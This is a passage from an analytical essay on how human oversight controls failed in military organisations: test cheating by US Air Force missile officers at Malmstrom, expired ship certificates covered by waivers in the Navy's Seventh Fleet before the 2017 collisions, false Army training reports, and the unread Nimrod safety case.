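| Late January | 92 | Officers suspected of cheating, or of knowing and not reporting it |
| 26 February | 98 | All cases at the time of Holmes's report |
| 26 February | 88 | Cases that Holmes reviewed; special investigators kept the other 10 |
| 26 February | 79 | Cases that Holmes substantiated; he cleared the other 9 officers |
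| 27 March | 100 | Everyone investigated by then |
| 27 March | 91 | Two different groups (see below) |
| 27 March | 82 | Officers facing discipline from their commanders |

People used the number 91 in two ways. Wilson meant the officers whose cases were with their commanders, which was 100 minus the 9 still with the special investigators. Others meant the officers who had not been cleared, which was 100 minus the 9 Holmes had found no case against. Subtracting both groups from 100 leaves 82.

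The estimate of how many officers had cheated also changed. In January, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Systemic Problems*, Wilson said that about 40 of the 92 officers were suspected of cheating and that the rest had probably known and kept quiet. Holmes's results were worse. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* breaks down his findings on the 79: 28 had both sent and received answers, 30 had received test information, 9 had asked for answers and got them, 4 had sent them, 3 had asked without success, and 5 had only known. In all, 67 officers had obtained test material, in a wing with about 190 missileers.

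### Why 90 percent was not enough

Missileers took three tests a month, each with about 30 questions. The pass mark was 90 percent, so an officer could get three questions wrong and still pass. But commanders used the scores to judge missileers, in some cases as the only difference between those they promoted and those they did not. Deborah Lee James, the Secretary of the Air Force, said that missileers saw even 95 percent as a failure. In remarks published by Air Force Global Strike Command, she called it a "terrible irony" that they had cheated to get 100 percent when they did not need to cheat to pass.

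A perfect score is much harder to get than a pass. An officer who has a 98 percent chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, will pass 99.7 percent of the tests but get a perfect score on only about 55 percent of them. The chance of getting all 90 questions right in a month is 16 percent. If most of a wing scores 100 percent month after month, its commanders should suspect that the questions are too easy or that somebody is helping.

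The scores mattered so much partly because commanders had little else to judge officers by, since successful watches are uneventful and look much alike. A good test record also helped an officer become an instructor. Instructors stood two watches a month instead of eight, according to the independent review that Welch and retired admiral John Harvey led for the Department of Defense (2014).

Commanders also had reason to want high averages because they used them to show superiors that a unit was ready for inspection. But once nearly everyone scores 100 percent, commanders can no longer use the test to identify the best or weakest officers. Guiberson (2015), in *Spiraling Down to Perfection?*, argues that they then have to rely on subjective impressions, and that the officers they pass over are likely to see this as favouritism.

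### Which control failed

Nobody has shown that any officer bypassed a launch procedure. Missileers continued to stand watch in pairs, and Wilson said the cheating had never put the safety or security of the nuclear force at risk. But the Air Force lost its evidence that both members of each pair were competent.

The compromised tests covered emergency war orders, the messages about targeting and launching missiles. A deputy who doesn't understand these messages can't tell whether the crew commander has misread one, so having a second officer in the room would not provide a check on the commander.

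Fujii-Takamoto explains that missileers formally qualified through a separate evaluation, valid for 12 months, and that the monthly tests were meant to keep their knowledge fresh in between. Holmes documented cheating on the monthly tests, but he also found that leaders and crews had come to treat them as a monthly certification of squadrons and individuals. An officer who cheated could get the same score without knowing the material, which made the score much like a rubber stamp.

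Some of the help came from the officer whom the junior was supposed to check. In an interview carried by WRVO (2014), former missile officer Edward Warren said that senior launch officers would look over a junior officer's answers before the test was handed in and hint at which ones to reconsider. He had received such help as a young officer and gave it as a commander. If a crew commander corrects the deputy's test, two perfect scores may reflect only one person's knowledge. If the commander misunderstands a war order, the deputy's corrected answer will contain the same mistake. The text messages could spread such mistakes well beyond a single crew, because everyone who relied on the same list of answers would repeat its errors.

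If the wing had paired its 190 or so missileers at random, more than half of the crews would have included at least one of the 67 who obtained test material, and in about one crew in eight, both members would have come from that group. These figures are only illustrative, because the cheating took place over two years, some officers did it only once, and many of them probably knew the subject anyway.

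Wilson went further and said that none of the officers had needed help to pass. That is plausible for most of them, but the test scores can't prove it because the cheating made the scores unreliable. Warren's account also suggests otherwise, since he said he had made sure that junior officers "didn't fail". The head of US Strategic Command evidently wanted better proof. He ordered the entire missile force to take another test at once, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* reported.

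The other control that failed was the duty to report a colleague. James said that things could have been very different if just one person had spoken up. The officers' decisions about whether to report were not independent, because the senders could choose people they trusted and anyone who had accepted answers would have had to report themselves too. The large number of witnesses therefore gave the Air Force much less protection than it might have expected. If each of the 79 officers had had an independent 5 percent chance of reporting the ring, the chance that none of them would do so would have been less than 2 percent.

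### Training, testing and tolerated help

Holmes found that the missile force had lost the separation between training and evaluation. Trainees need to be able to make mistakes and ask questions, but at the missile bases a mistake in training could keep an officer off the watch roster. Missileers therefore had strong reason to hide what they did not know. Wilson told reporters that even launch simulator sessions had "evolved into evaluations".

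The wing's division of work added to the problem. According to Burns, a single support squadron gave the monthly tests and evaluated the crews, and Lowther puts the instructors in the same squadron. This weakened the separation of duties, because low scores would have reflected badly on the squadron's own teaching. The squadrons that stood watch had little part in training their own crews.

Supervision of the tests was also loose. Missileers could have phones in the test area, and senior leaders tended to stay away from the classroom because they thought their presence was disruptive. When leaders tried to check that a test was fair, they took it together before the crews did. Many missileers saw this as the leaders helping one another.

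Holmes concluded that leaders had pressed for very high scores "while tacitly condoning" crew commanders and test supervisors who took care of junior officers. The Associated Press' *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership* reports that, before some missileers reached their first base, instructors on the initial 100-day course in California had "conditioned" them to expect such help. In Holmes's survey of missileers, 60.2 percent agreed to some degree that their squadron's leaders knew of improper behaviour, and 10.4 percent chose not to answer.

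The survey is weaker evidence than that figure suggests. Holmes carried it out after the scandal became public, when missileers had a reason to spread the blame, and "improper behaviour" could mean anything from a hint about one question to a full list of answers. He found no commander who had taken part in the texting or known about it. But most of the commanders, whom one crew member described as "just another generation of cheaters", had once been junior missileers, so they almost certainly knew about the custom of helping.

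The Air Force removed nine of Malmstrom's commanders and other leaders, and the wing commander resigned. A reporter asked Wilson whether he was punishing them for missing the cheating or for the micromanagement that had encouraged it. Wilson replied that commanders should know what is going on in a squadron without directing everyone's actions. Malmstrom's commanders had been poorly placed to know what was going on. A missile squadron consisted mostly of lieutenants and captains under one or two lieutenant colonels, with very few majors in between, and Holmes found that the crews were loyal to one another rather than to their leaders.

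### Micro-perfection and the full roster

Welch and Harvey finished their review in June 2014, after visiting nuclear units in the Air Force and the Navy. They used the term "micro-perfection" for the demand that nobody make any mistake in any task, however trivial. They thought leaders made this demand mainly to protect themselves from outside criticism, and that it increased the risk of serious failure by taking time and attention away from important work.

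The reviewers also found that preparing for inspections had displaced the mission. In 2013 Minot's missile wing went through 32 inspections and similar exercises, which took more than 100 days, not counting 59 other visits. The Department of Defense had already dropped many of its rules on keeping records about people cleared for nuclear duty, but the reviewers found no commander who had stopped following them. Most commanders admitted keeping up the extra paperwork as a defence against inspectors.

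An inspection is a second check on a whole unit, and it loses its value when the unit organises its work around what the inspectors will look at. The inspectors then find excellent records but learn little about the work behind them. Minot showed inspectors its "A Team" before 2007, with the same effect, and the extra inspections after the transfer gave every unit more reason to do something similar.

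Staffing figures were also misleading. Units regularly reported 100 percent staffing, but in one case that the Department of Defense reviewers thought fairly typical, a unit had 140 percent of its authorised apprentices and only 40 percent of its authorised technicians and supervisors. Commanders could have revealed such a shortage by lowering the unit's readiness rating, but they were reluctant to.

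Such a shortage can make a two-person check ineffective without leaving a gap on the roster. Suppose a job requires five pairs of qualified technicians, but the unit has only four qualified people and plenty of apprentices. It can form two qualified pairs and leave the rest of the work undone, or it can form four pairs, each with one qualified person and an apprentice who signs but would not recognise a subtle mistake.

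Welch and Harvey based their conclusions largely on what people told them and on their own experience. They did not estimate how often these problems led to errors, and they could not confirm a widespread belief that initial training had got worse. According to Talking Points Memo's *Air Force Damaged Nuclear Missile, Hid Mishap From Pentagon Review*, the Air Force also kept at least one relevant fact from them, an accident that had damaged a Minuteman missile in May 2014, about two weeks before the date on their report.

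### The Navy's case at Charleston

At about the same time, the Navy was dealing with cheating at its nuclear training unit in Charleston, South Carolina, where sailors learn to run ships' reactors. The exam was part of an advanced qualification that sailors needed for promotion to chief petty officer. They moved their families to Charleston for the chance to earn it, and some bought houses. They often worked 12-hour days and then studied.

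Welch and Harvey found "remarkably common characteristics" in the Malmstrom and Charleston scandals. In both places, a test that had once measured whether people could do a task now decided their careers, and the people taking it doubted that it measured anything useful. But sailors at Charleston needed the qualification itself, while missileers wanted a perfect score on a test they could already pass. Elsewhere in the Navy's nuclear force, sailors said exams became harder whenever too many people passed, so that outsiders would not think the programme lax.

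The Navy's investigation focused on the accused and did not examine whether the wider organisation had contributed. The case is still useful because the Navy had its own leaders, training and traditions, so a few bad officers at Malmstrom cannot account for both scandals. The comparison does not show how often career pressure leads to cheating, because the reviewers looked at two places where cheating had come to light and not at places with similar tests and no cheating.

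### Were these personal failures?

Wilson put much of the blame on individuals. He told reporters that three of the four officers at the centre of the cheating were also under investigation for drugs, and that without these people the incident would probably never have happened. The other two missile bases had similar tests and pressure for perfect scores, but Holmes's team found no evidence of cheating there. About half of Malmstrom's own missileers also took no part. Those who did knew what they were doing. Missileers told investigators that collaborating on tests was cheating, but that there were "different levels of cheating". Even Guiberson, whose essay mainly attacks perfection as a standard, writes that the breakdown ultimately lay in individual choices.

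But the evidence that the other bases were free of cheating is weak. At Malmstrom, investigators could read the officers' text messages. At the other bases, they held discussion groups and asked every crew member to disclose any cheating they knew about, even if it incriminated themselves or their friends. This approach relied on the duty to report, which had failed at Malmstrom for two years. When reporters objected, Wilson said that investigators had gone where the evidence led. In July 2014, former officers said in a report carried by Michigan Public (2014) that missileers had also cheated at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming.

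Wilson's claim that 99.5 percent of his command did excellent work every day was also a weak defence, because most of the command's more than 25,000 people never took a launch officer's test. The 100 officers under investigation were about half of the missileers at Malmstrom and a fifth of those in the entire force.

Four people could have spread the answers to so many phones, but that doesn't explain why 67 officers were willing to take them. Three-quarters of the accused were lieutenants. Tony Carr, a retired Air Force officer, told the Associated Press that they had probably adopted the standards they found when they arrived. That fits what Warren and the trainees said about expecting help. The accused came from all three of the Air Force's routes to becoming an officer, so there is no sign that one route had produced an especially dishonest group.

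Each officer who cheated was still responsible for it, and personal integrity may explain why one missileer accepted answers while another did not. But it does not adequately explain cheating on this scale, especially since Army officers have described similar false reporting about their training. Removing the four ringleaders earlier would have stopped their text messages, but missileers would still have had the same reason to want perfect scores and would still have been accustomed to helping one another get them.

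### The reforms and their results

By February 2015, according to Lowther, 16 officers had received punishments that included a reprimand and loss of pay. Most of the others got milder administrative penalties. The Air Force almost immediately stopped recording test scores and graded the tests as pass or fail, with the pass mark still at 90 percent. Later it replaced the monthly tests with an extra session in the launch simulator, where crews could make mistakes without losing their place on the watch roster.

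Pass-or-fail grading removes the reason to turn a 95 into a 100, but an officer about to fail still has a reason to cheat. The simulator is a better remedy because a crew has to carry out the task while somebody watches, so a list of answers is of little use. Wilson also planned to copy the Air Force's flying units by giving missileers a full evaluation every 17 months. It would include written tests, a simulated emergency and observation during a real watch.

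Instructors moved from the support squadron to the missile squadrons, which should help separate teaching from evaluation. The Air Force also began making crew commanders responsible for training their own deputies. This may make the two members of a crew more dependent on each other, because a deputy can learn the commander's mistakes. Evaluators from outside the crew would then become more important.

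The nuclear command received funding for 1,102 more posts, over 700 of them for the missile force. Each missile squadron got two assistant operations officers to fill the gap between its commanders and its crews. When Lowther went back to the three bases after a year, he found a "stark contrast". He reported that the Air Force had carried out, or was still carrying out, 98 percent of the recommendations from its own improvement programme. Lowther was not a detached observer, since he had served on Holmes's team. Some of the more experienced missileers worried that a new commander or Air Force Secretary might move the money and people elsewhere.

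Welch and Harvey recommended that a separate defence agency stop inspecting units alongside the service's own inspectors. They also wanted inspectors to report on whether headquarters was helping or hindering a unit. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Department of Defense Nuclear Enterprise Reviews* that 13 of the 175 recommendations from the 2014 reviews concerned visits and inspections, and that the Joint Staff had revised one of its instructions to deal with some of them. The department had split the 175 recommendations into 247 smaller items and closed only 20 of these items by April 2016. Officials expected it to take 15 years, until about 2031, to carry out most of the recommendations and learn whether they had worked.

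Five years later, GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2021) reported that the department was still closing recommendations but had trouble measuring results. GAO looked mainly at the troops who guard nuclear weapons and found that a key measure for many of the recommendations about them relied on bad data. It also judged the department's morale surveys too unreliable to show progress because of data-entry errors, missing data and low response rates. None of these measures would show whether launch officers knew their war orders. Under the department's procedure, officials normally had to confirm that the underlying problem was gone before they closed a recommendation, but data like these gave them little basis for doing so. The department had not worked out how to monitor the force's long-standing problems. It accepted all four of GAO's recommendations.

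## Short-handed units: Seventh Fleet waivers and Army reports

In the summer of 2017, two US Navy destroyers based in Japan collided with merchant ships. USS Fitzgerald's collision with the container ship ACX Crystal on 17 June killed seven sailors, and USS John S. McCain's collision with the tanker Alnic MC on 21 August killed ten. Both destroyers belonged to the Seventh Fleet, which runs American naval operations in the western Pacific. Its ships were so busy that many had missed the training needed to renew their certificates, and the Navy had a standard document for letting them sail anyway. Headquarters knew that certificates had expired and kept sending the ships out, so nobody had to cheat as the missileers at Malmstrom had.

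### How the Navy certifies a ship

A warship needs a separate certificate for each kind of task, such as navigation, seamanship or surface warfare (fighting other ships). The U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017), which a team under the head of Fleet Forces Command wrote in 60 days after the collisions, describes how a ship earns one. After major repairs, the ship's immediate superior, usually a destroyer squadron, sends assessors aboard for a "check ride" to see whether the crew can navigate safely. Then the Afloat Training Group, which trains and assesses crews for the commander of the surface force, inspects the equipment, teaches the crew and watches it perform a final set of exercises. For the navigation certificate, these include anchoring at a precise spot.

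One part of the Navy is meant to prepare ships and decide whether to certify them as ready, and a separate operational commander then gives them missions. The reviewers found that in Japan nobody kept the two responsibilities apart, and no independent organisation checked that the certifiers were maintaining their standards.

The schedule also set aside no time for training. John Pendleton, a director at GAO, told the Senate in September 2017 that the Navy planned for US-based cruisers and destroyers to spend 26 percent of their time training. For those based in Japan, the planned figure was zero (Pendleton 2017, *Navy Readiness*). They spent a third of their time in maintenance and the rest deployed, and their crews had to "train on the margins", in whatever gaps they could find.

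### A plan in place of a certificate

When a ship could not renew an expired certificate, its crew wrote a Risk Assessment Mitigation Plan. The plan gave the reason for the lapse, the risks of sailing without the certificate, ways to reduce them, such as extra supervision or borrowed specialists, and a date for recertifying. Headquarters was supposed to weigh the plan before deciding how to use the ship. The plan was in effect a waiver, which is formal permission to proceed without meeting a requirement. The Navy expected such lapses to be rare.

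They became normal within about two years.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired warfare certificates, cruisers and destroyers in Japan | 7% (January 2015) | 37% (June 2017) | Pendleton |
| Completed warfare certificates, ships in Japan | 93% (2014) | 62% (2016) | U.S. Navy |
| Average days under way, Seventh Fleet cruisers and destroyers | 116 (2015) | 162 (2016) | U.S. Navy |

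GAO and the Navy agree closely on the certificates. More than two-thirds of the expired ones had been out of date for at least five months, longer than a brief gap between exercises. CNN (2017) reported GAO's finding that eight of the 11 cruisers and destroyers in Japan had expired certificates in seamanship, air warfare and undersea warfare.

According to the U.S. Navy's reviewers, nearly every ship in Japan had at least one expired certificate, and each had a mitigation plan to cover it. Almost all the plans gave the same cause, too little time for training, and the same remedy, rescheduling it, so an officer would have learned little from reading one before signing. Rescheduling did nothing for a crew that went to sea before the new date. The new dates were also unreliable, because operations forced the cancellation of 84 training events for ships in Japan. The reviewers concluded that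 the plans had become an "administrative acknowledgement" of the lapse.

### Too few sailors, working too long

The Navy shrank from 333 ships in 1998 to 277 in 2017 but kept about 100 deployed throughout. It also cut crews in the early 2000s to save money, a policy it called "optimal manning" and later partly reversed. A 2014 Navy study found that sailors were on duty 108 hours a week, while the Navy's planning standard allowed 81. Pendleton told the Senate that GAO had found no analysis to support the original cuts.

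Counting only the number of sailors hid part of the shortage. The Navy measures "fill", the share of posts that are occupied, and "fit", the share held by someone with the right skill and seniority. To help ships elsewhere, it lowered the fit target for ships in Japan from 95 to 92 percent and left the fill target at 95. The reviewers estimated that seven or eight people on a destroyer might then have the wrong rank or experience, with no change in crew size. From 2016, the ships fell below even these targets. The nuclear force's staffing figures had misled commanders in much the same way.

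From May 2017, ships in Japan filled some gaps by borrowing 49 sailors with scarce skills from ships under repair. Many of the borrowing ships, which were about to deploy, could not otherwise have met the requirements to go. Lending could also turn a qualification into a rubber stamp. Three of the people on McCain's bridge on 21 August came from the cruiser USS Antietam. The duty list showed them as qualified, but two of them had qualification dates that matched the day they reported aboard. Neither had gone through any requalification on McCain, and somebody had carried over their old qualifications. The Navy had sent the Antietam sailors mainly to get time at sea while their ship was in repair, so McCain's own shortages don't explain this lapse.

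### What caused the collisions

Investigators found that McCain's captain saw the helmsman struggling to control both steering and speed, and ordered the team to split the work between two consoles. The team moved the steering to the second console without realising it, and the helmsman wrongly reported that the steering had failed. When the captain ordered the ship to slow down, the sailor at the second console slowed only one of the two propeller shafts, which turned the ship harder to port and across the tanker's path. Steering control moved between stations four times in the last two minutes before the collision.

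Fitzgerald was crossing a crowded sea lane at night. The watch failed to tell apart two vessels that were close together, and the sailors in the combat information centre, who tracked other ships by radar, weren't paying attention. The officer in charge first meant to turn right but then ordered a left turn, which the crew carried out only about 30 seconds before the impact.

Fatigue is fairly well documented too. The sailors on Fitzgerald's late watch had started their day at six in the morning and worked a full schedule. On McCain, the second-in-command and the navigator had recommended that the larger team used in confined waters take over at 5:00, when the ship would enter the traffic lanes. The captain delayed this until 6:00, partly to let the crew rest, and stayed on the bridge to compensate. The collision happened at 5:24. This is the clearest case in which tiredness led a ship to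 go without a safeguard, but the captain made that decision himself, and it had nothing to do with a mitigation plan.

The link between the collisions and the expired certificates is much less certain. The U.S. Navy's reviewers studied four accidents, including Antietam's grounding in January and a collision in May, when the cruiser USS Lake Champlain turned in front of a fishing boat and the boat struck it. All four ships had passed their check rides and held valid navigation certificates, so they needed no waiver for the certificate that sounds most relevant.

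The navigation exercises did not test whether a crew could keep track of other ships, or whether the bridge and the combat information centre worked together. Assessors who examined Fitzgerald in February 2017 noted poor bridge communication beside most of the individual exercises, but their summary did not mention it, and the ship passed. Three of the four ships had also received shortened navigation training and check rides after long repairs.

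All four ships had surface warfare certificates that had expired between nine and 17 months earlier. The harder exercises for that certificate do require the bridge and the combat information centre to cooperate. The reviewers inferred that the lapse had removed a chance to make up for the weak navigation tests, which is plausible, but nobody can say how much it mattered. Lake Champlain was not based in Japan, and nearly every ship that was had some expired certificate, so having one does not distinguish the ships that collided from the ships that didn't.

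Before 2017, the accident figures had seemed to support the Navy's choices. The number of accidents had been falling slowly, and senior leaders heard in a 2013 safety briefing that lost training had no apparent correlation with accidents. When the reviewers went back to the raw data, they found elementary errors in the analysis.

### Could anyone have refused?

The Afloat Training Group could withhold a certificate, but that did not keep the ship in port, because a mitigation plan could take the certificate's place. The captain wrote the plan and could in theory have used it to argue against sailing. But crews, particularly those in Japan, told the U.S. Navy's reviewers they believed their captain could not say "no", whatever the consequences for the ship. They gave these interviews after 17 deaths, and crews' beliefs about their captains are weaker evidence than a record of captains who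 objected and were overruled.

The Seventh Fleet's commander had authority over the use of uncertified ships and could have kept them in port. But the fleet was also responsible for carrying out the missions. Demands came from several sources without any ranking, so that "every task was a priority", and from November 2016 the fleet held no scheduling conferences at which officers could have weighed one task against another. It generally did not ask for more ships, and ships in the United States had little capacity to spare. Turning down a plan would have meant leaving a mission undone, and a commander could justify accepting one by pointing to a long run of uncertified ships that had come home safely.

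The Strategic Readiness Review, a separate, independent inquiry for the Navy's Secretary, looked further up the hierarchy. It concluded that leaders had gradually accepted more risk to get missions done and had relaxed safety standards to meet operational and budget demands, according to the U.S. Navy's (2018) statement to a House committee. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Releases High-Level Readiness Review* quotes the inquiry's call for independent checks and balances to keep deviations from becoming normal again.

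The National Interest's *Who Watches the Watchers in the U.S. Navy?* objected that the inquiry's abstract language excused senior leaders for their part in the accidents. The phrase "leaders accepted risk", for example, doesn't show which officer approved which plan, or whether that officer tried to refuse. Clark (2017), in *Reviewing the Navy's Strategic Readiness Review*, also criticised the inquiry for offering little hard data. A count of the plans that headquarters sent back would be better evidence than either inquiry's general statements. On the available evidence, several people had the formal power to stop a ship, but the system made that power very hard to use.

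### Crews and fatigue since 2017

GAO has been firmer than the Navy about the role of crewing. In April 2024 it stated that crew shortfalls had contributed to the fatal collisions and that the Navy had historically assigned fewer people to ships than safe operation required. The shortfalls were still hard to see in the Navy's data. According to gCaptain's *GAO Urges U.S. Navy to Improve Ship Crewing Data Management*, the rules for calculating skill and experience counted some junior sailors as filling senior posts.

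By late 2023 the Navy was nearly 14,000 enlisted sailors short of what its carriers, surface ships and attack submarines needed, according to a GAO study covered in Navy Times' *How a sailor shortage is crippling ship maintenance at sea* (2024). For that study, *Navy Readiness* (2024), GAO surveyed executive officers, the second-in-command on each ship, and 63 percent said it was moderately to extremely difficult to complete repairs under way with the sailors they had. The Navy did not track how many sailors were assigned to a ship but unavailable for duty, for instance because another ship had borrowed them.

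Sailors on short-handed ships also slept less because they had more work to do. Military Times' *Watchdog* (2023) reported that Navy officials said they were developing a 15-year plan to fully crew the fleet. By then the Navy had carried out four of GAO's eight 2021 recommendations on fatigue, crewing and training, including one to collect fatigue data systematically. GAO warned that sailors would probably continue to sleep too little until the Navy dealt with the crew shortages.

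### Army officers and the 297-day year

The Seventh Fleet's mitigation plans at least recorded that a certificate had expired. Army officers with too little time for training have often reported that they completed it. Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras, two retired officers at the US Army War College, describe how this happens in *Lying to Ourselves* (2015). They held discussions with "scores" of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders, and with Pentagon staff who receive the reports.

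They started from a tally Wong published in 2002, which found that higher headquarters required 297 days of training from a company commander who had 256 days available. Even a commander who wasted no time could complete only about 86 percent of it. In 2012 Army inspectors visited 16 locations and found none where companies could finish all the training and administrative tasks in the cycle that prepared them to deploy. Yet the briefing slides that reached headquarters almost always showed 100 percent.

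Officers explained how units made up the difference. One captain said that in squads of nine, the "smartest dude" took an online course nine times to get a certificate for each member. Another said his unit had gathered its platoons around the radio, told them "Don't touch girls", and reported the quarter's training on preventing sexual assault as complete.

Army rules require a superior to counsel each officer face to face every quarter, and the officer, the superior and the superior's own superior must all initial or sign a form to confirm it. Wong and Gerras write that the sessions very seldom take place, and that people invent the dates, taking care that none falls on a weekend. The extra signatures add nothing, because all three people know how the form gets filled in and none expects the others to object.

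Most of these officers regarded themselves as honest, and many at first denied ever giving a false report, but about 20 minutes into a discussion they usually hinted that they had. Wong and Gerras explain this as ethical fading, in which a person stops seeing a decision as a moral one. Euphemisms contribute, since "checking the box" doesn't sound like lying, and so does repetition. An officer may feel uneasy the first time he signs for a session that never happened, but after dozens of such forms he signs just to move the paperwork along. It is also easier to mark a false "yes" on a computer form than to tell a commander the same thing in person, and easier still if nobody seems to read the form.

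Officers put aside any remaining doubts about lying by saying that the requirement was stupid or that they were protecting their soldiers. One captain changed the distance in a report on a roadside bomb so that a lieutenant with a possible brain injury would not be evacuated, which would have left the platoon without a leader. The people who received the reports often knew that the data were unreliable, and one staff officer at the Pentagon said that "nobody believes the data".

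The study is good evidence that these practices exist and of how officers justify them, but poor evidence of how common they are. Wong and Gerras don't say how many people they spoke to or how they chose them, and they pressed officers who gave evasive answers. Their claim that officers routinely lie rests on these anonymous conversations, though few people would invent such stories about themselves. The 297-day tally was 13 years old when they used it. They also cite a 1970 War College study that had already found inaccurate reporting "rampant", so the recent growth in requirements can't be the whole cause.

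War on the Rocks' *Lying to Ourselves* accepted the study's findings and called the study devastating, while RallyPoint's *Army's paradox* described readers who felt that the study had unfairly questioned the officer corps' integrity. The editors who reprinted Wong and Gerras's *Lying to Ourselves, Part Three* for naval readers noted that the problem was not limited to one service.

The Navy has since produced the kind of figure the Army study lacks, although for equipment. Its reviewers found that surface ships had on average recorded only 18 percent of the faults that an outside inspection board found when it watched crews do the same maintenance. The reviewers attributed this largely to crews not knowing their equipment well enough, so the figure doesn't show that anyone lied. Overload may have contributed, as a ship could receive up to 238 separate inspections and assistance visits in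 three years.

### Lack of time and lack of power

A sergeant who prints certificates for a course nobody took might well run the course if he had time, so more staff or fewer requirements would help him. The officer who received a mitigation plan in Japan had a different problem. He could see from the plan that the certificate had expired, so he did not need more time to check, but he had no way to act on this without stopping a mission his superiors wanted.

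Suppose a reviewer notices 90 percent of the ships that are unfit to sail but feels able to hold back only one in ten of those. The review then stops 9 percent of unfit ships. If extra staff raise the share he notices to 99 percent, the review stops 9.9 percent. If he can instead hold back nine in ten of the unfit ships he notices, the review stops 81 percent without extra staff.

In practice the two problems make each other worse. The Seventh Fleet's ships lost their certificates for lack of training time, and somebody then had to decide whether to hold them back. Army officers had too few days to meet every requirement and could not safely admit it. One told Wong and Gerras that a commander who truthfully reported 85 percent would be the only one in the Army to do so. To address both problems, Wong and Gerras recommend that a central authority cut the list of requirements and that senior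 leaders accept a report of 85 percent. For minor matters, they would replace the officer's signature with sampling or audits, which do not depend on what the officer is willing to admit.

After the collisions, the U.S. Navy's reviewers recommended cancelling every mitigation plan in Japan until assessors had re-examined the ships. They also wanted a permanent headquarters there to maintain, train and certify ships, so that the people assigning missions would no longer do that work. The new assessments lasted two days, with the first spent in port checking crewing, qualifications and equipment. According to the Seventh Fleet, a ship that failed the first day could not go to sea for the second. The assessors could therefore keep a ship in port, a power the training group had lost when a mitigation plan could replace a certificate. Whether they could retain that power depended on the demand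 for ships. As Clark pointed out, the Navy Secretary had accepted that the Navy would have to say "no" to some deployments unless the fleet grew to a sustainable size.

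## Nimrod, 2006: a safety case signed off without proper checking

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Eighteen months earlier, Britain's Ministry of Defence had finished a four-year study of the Nimrod fleet that was meant to find this kind of danger. The manufacturer wrote most of the study, a ministry team accepted it and an independent adviser signed it off. The people who approved the study had not read it properly, so they did not know how much was missing from it, whereas the US Navy's commanders in Japan at least knew which certificates their ships lacked.

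The Defence Secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister known for aviation cases, to investigate. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), criticised ten people by name and made 90 recommendations.

### A fire the crew could not reach

Eleven minutes after XV230 had refuelled from a tanker aircraft, its crew reported warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor, according to *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, an account by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance. Within a minute the fire had breached the pressurised hull. The crew turned towards Kandahar and sent a Mayday call, and their last radio message came five minutes after the first warning.

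The fire probably began in a closed compartment next to a fuel tank, where a duct carried air at about 400°C. The manufacturer fitted the duct in about 1969. In about 1979 it added a cooling system that used the same hot air, and in about 1989 it added permanent equipment for refuelling in flight. Haddon-Cave concluded that all three changes introduced design flaws. He thought fuel had most likely overflowed through a valve further forward during refuelling and run back along the fuselage into the compartment.

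If so, nothing on the aircraft had broken. The Military Aviation Authority, the regulator Britain set up after the accident, says in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* that the valve and the duct both worked as designed and that the crew flew the aircraft correctly. A mechanic looking for faulty parts could easily have passed the aircraft. To find the danger, somebody had to consider what would happen when two working systems sat close together.

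### What the safety case was for

That was the purpose of the study, which was a safety case. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It lists the hazards, assesses how likely and how severe each one is, and shows what keeps the risk acceptable. British rules made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. Work on the Nimrod's had already begun in April 2001. It lasted until March 2005 and cost over £400,000.

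Three organisations took part. BAE Systems, the successor to the companies that had built the Nimrod, identified and assessed the hazards in the first two phases. The Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the ministry office that looked after the fleet, was BAE's customer and had to check and accept its work. The team then carried out the third phase, deciding what to do about the remaining risks. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

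On paper, this arrangement combined separation of duties with an independent sign-off. But in the third phase the project team wrote part of the safety case as well as checking it, so QinetiQ was the only one of the three parties that had not written any of it.

### From the draft to the sign-off

Haddon-Cave found that BAE planned the work poorly and then rushed it. According to his executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the company left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". The two groups overlapped, and the fire hazard from the hot-air duct, labelled H73 in the safety case, was in both. For many of the open hazards, BAE only vaguely recommended further work.

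BAE presented the results at handover meetings in 2004. Its staff gave the impression that they had finished the task and the customer could sign it off, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. Haddon-Cave later told a nuclear industry conference, in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

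BAE's own reports included the open hazards, so the concealment could work only on people who relied on the presentation. A reviewer with no expertise in fuel systems could have discovered that the work was unfinished by picking ten hazards at random and looking them up. With 40 percent of the hazards open, he would have expected to find about four open ones, and the chance of finding none was under 1 percent.

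| Organisation | Its job | What it knew or had read | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | Identify and assess the hazards | Knew that large gaps remained | Presented the work as complete |
| Project team | Check BAE's work and settle the remaining risks | Had not read the reports carefully | Accepted the work and rated H73 "Tolerable" |
| QinetiQ | Give independent advice | Had not read any of BAE's reports | Signed the work off |

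The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* lists Haddon-Cave's findings about each person. At the project team, the wing commander who was supposed to manage the safety case handed it "wholesale" to a civilian official with too little experience. The team's leader, Group Captain George Baber, did not take reasonable care before signing. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed employee to the most important handover meeting, and its task manager signed off reports, or approved their sign-off, without reading them.

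The project team then had to deal with the hazards BAE had left open, and the civilian official assessed them himself in what Haddon-Cave called a "slapdash" manner. When he realised he had overlooked important matters, he covered up the mistake instead of telling his superiors. Rating H73 as "Tolerable" was arguably more harmful than leaving it open, since a later reader could at least have seen from an open entry that the work was unfinished.

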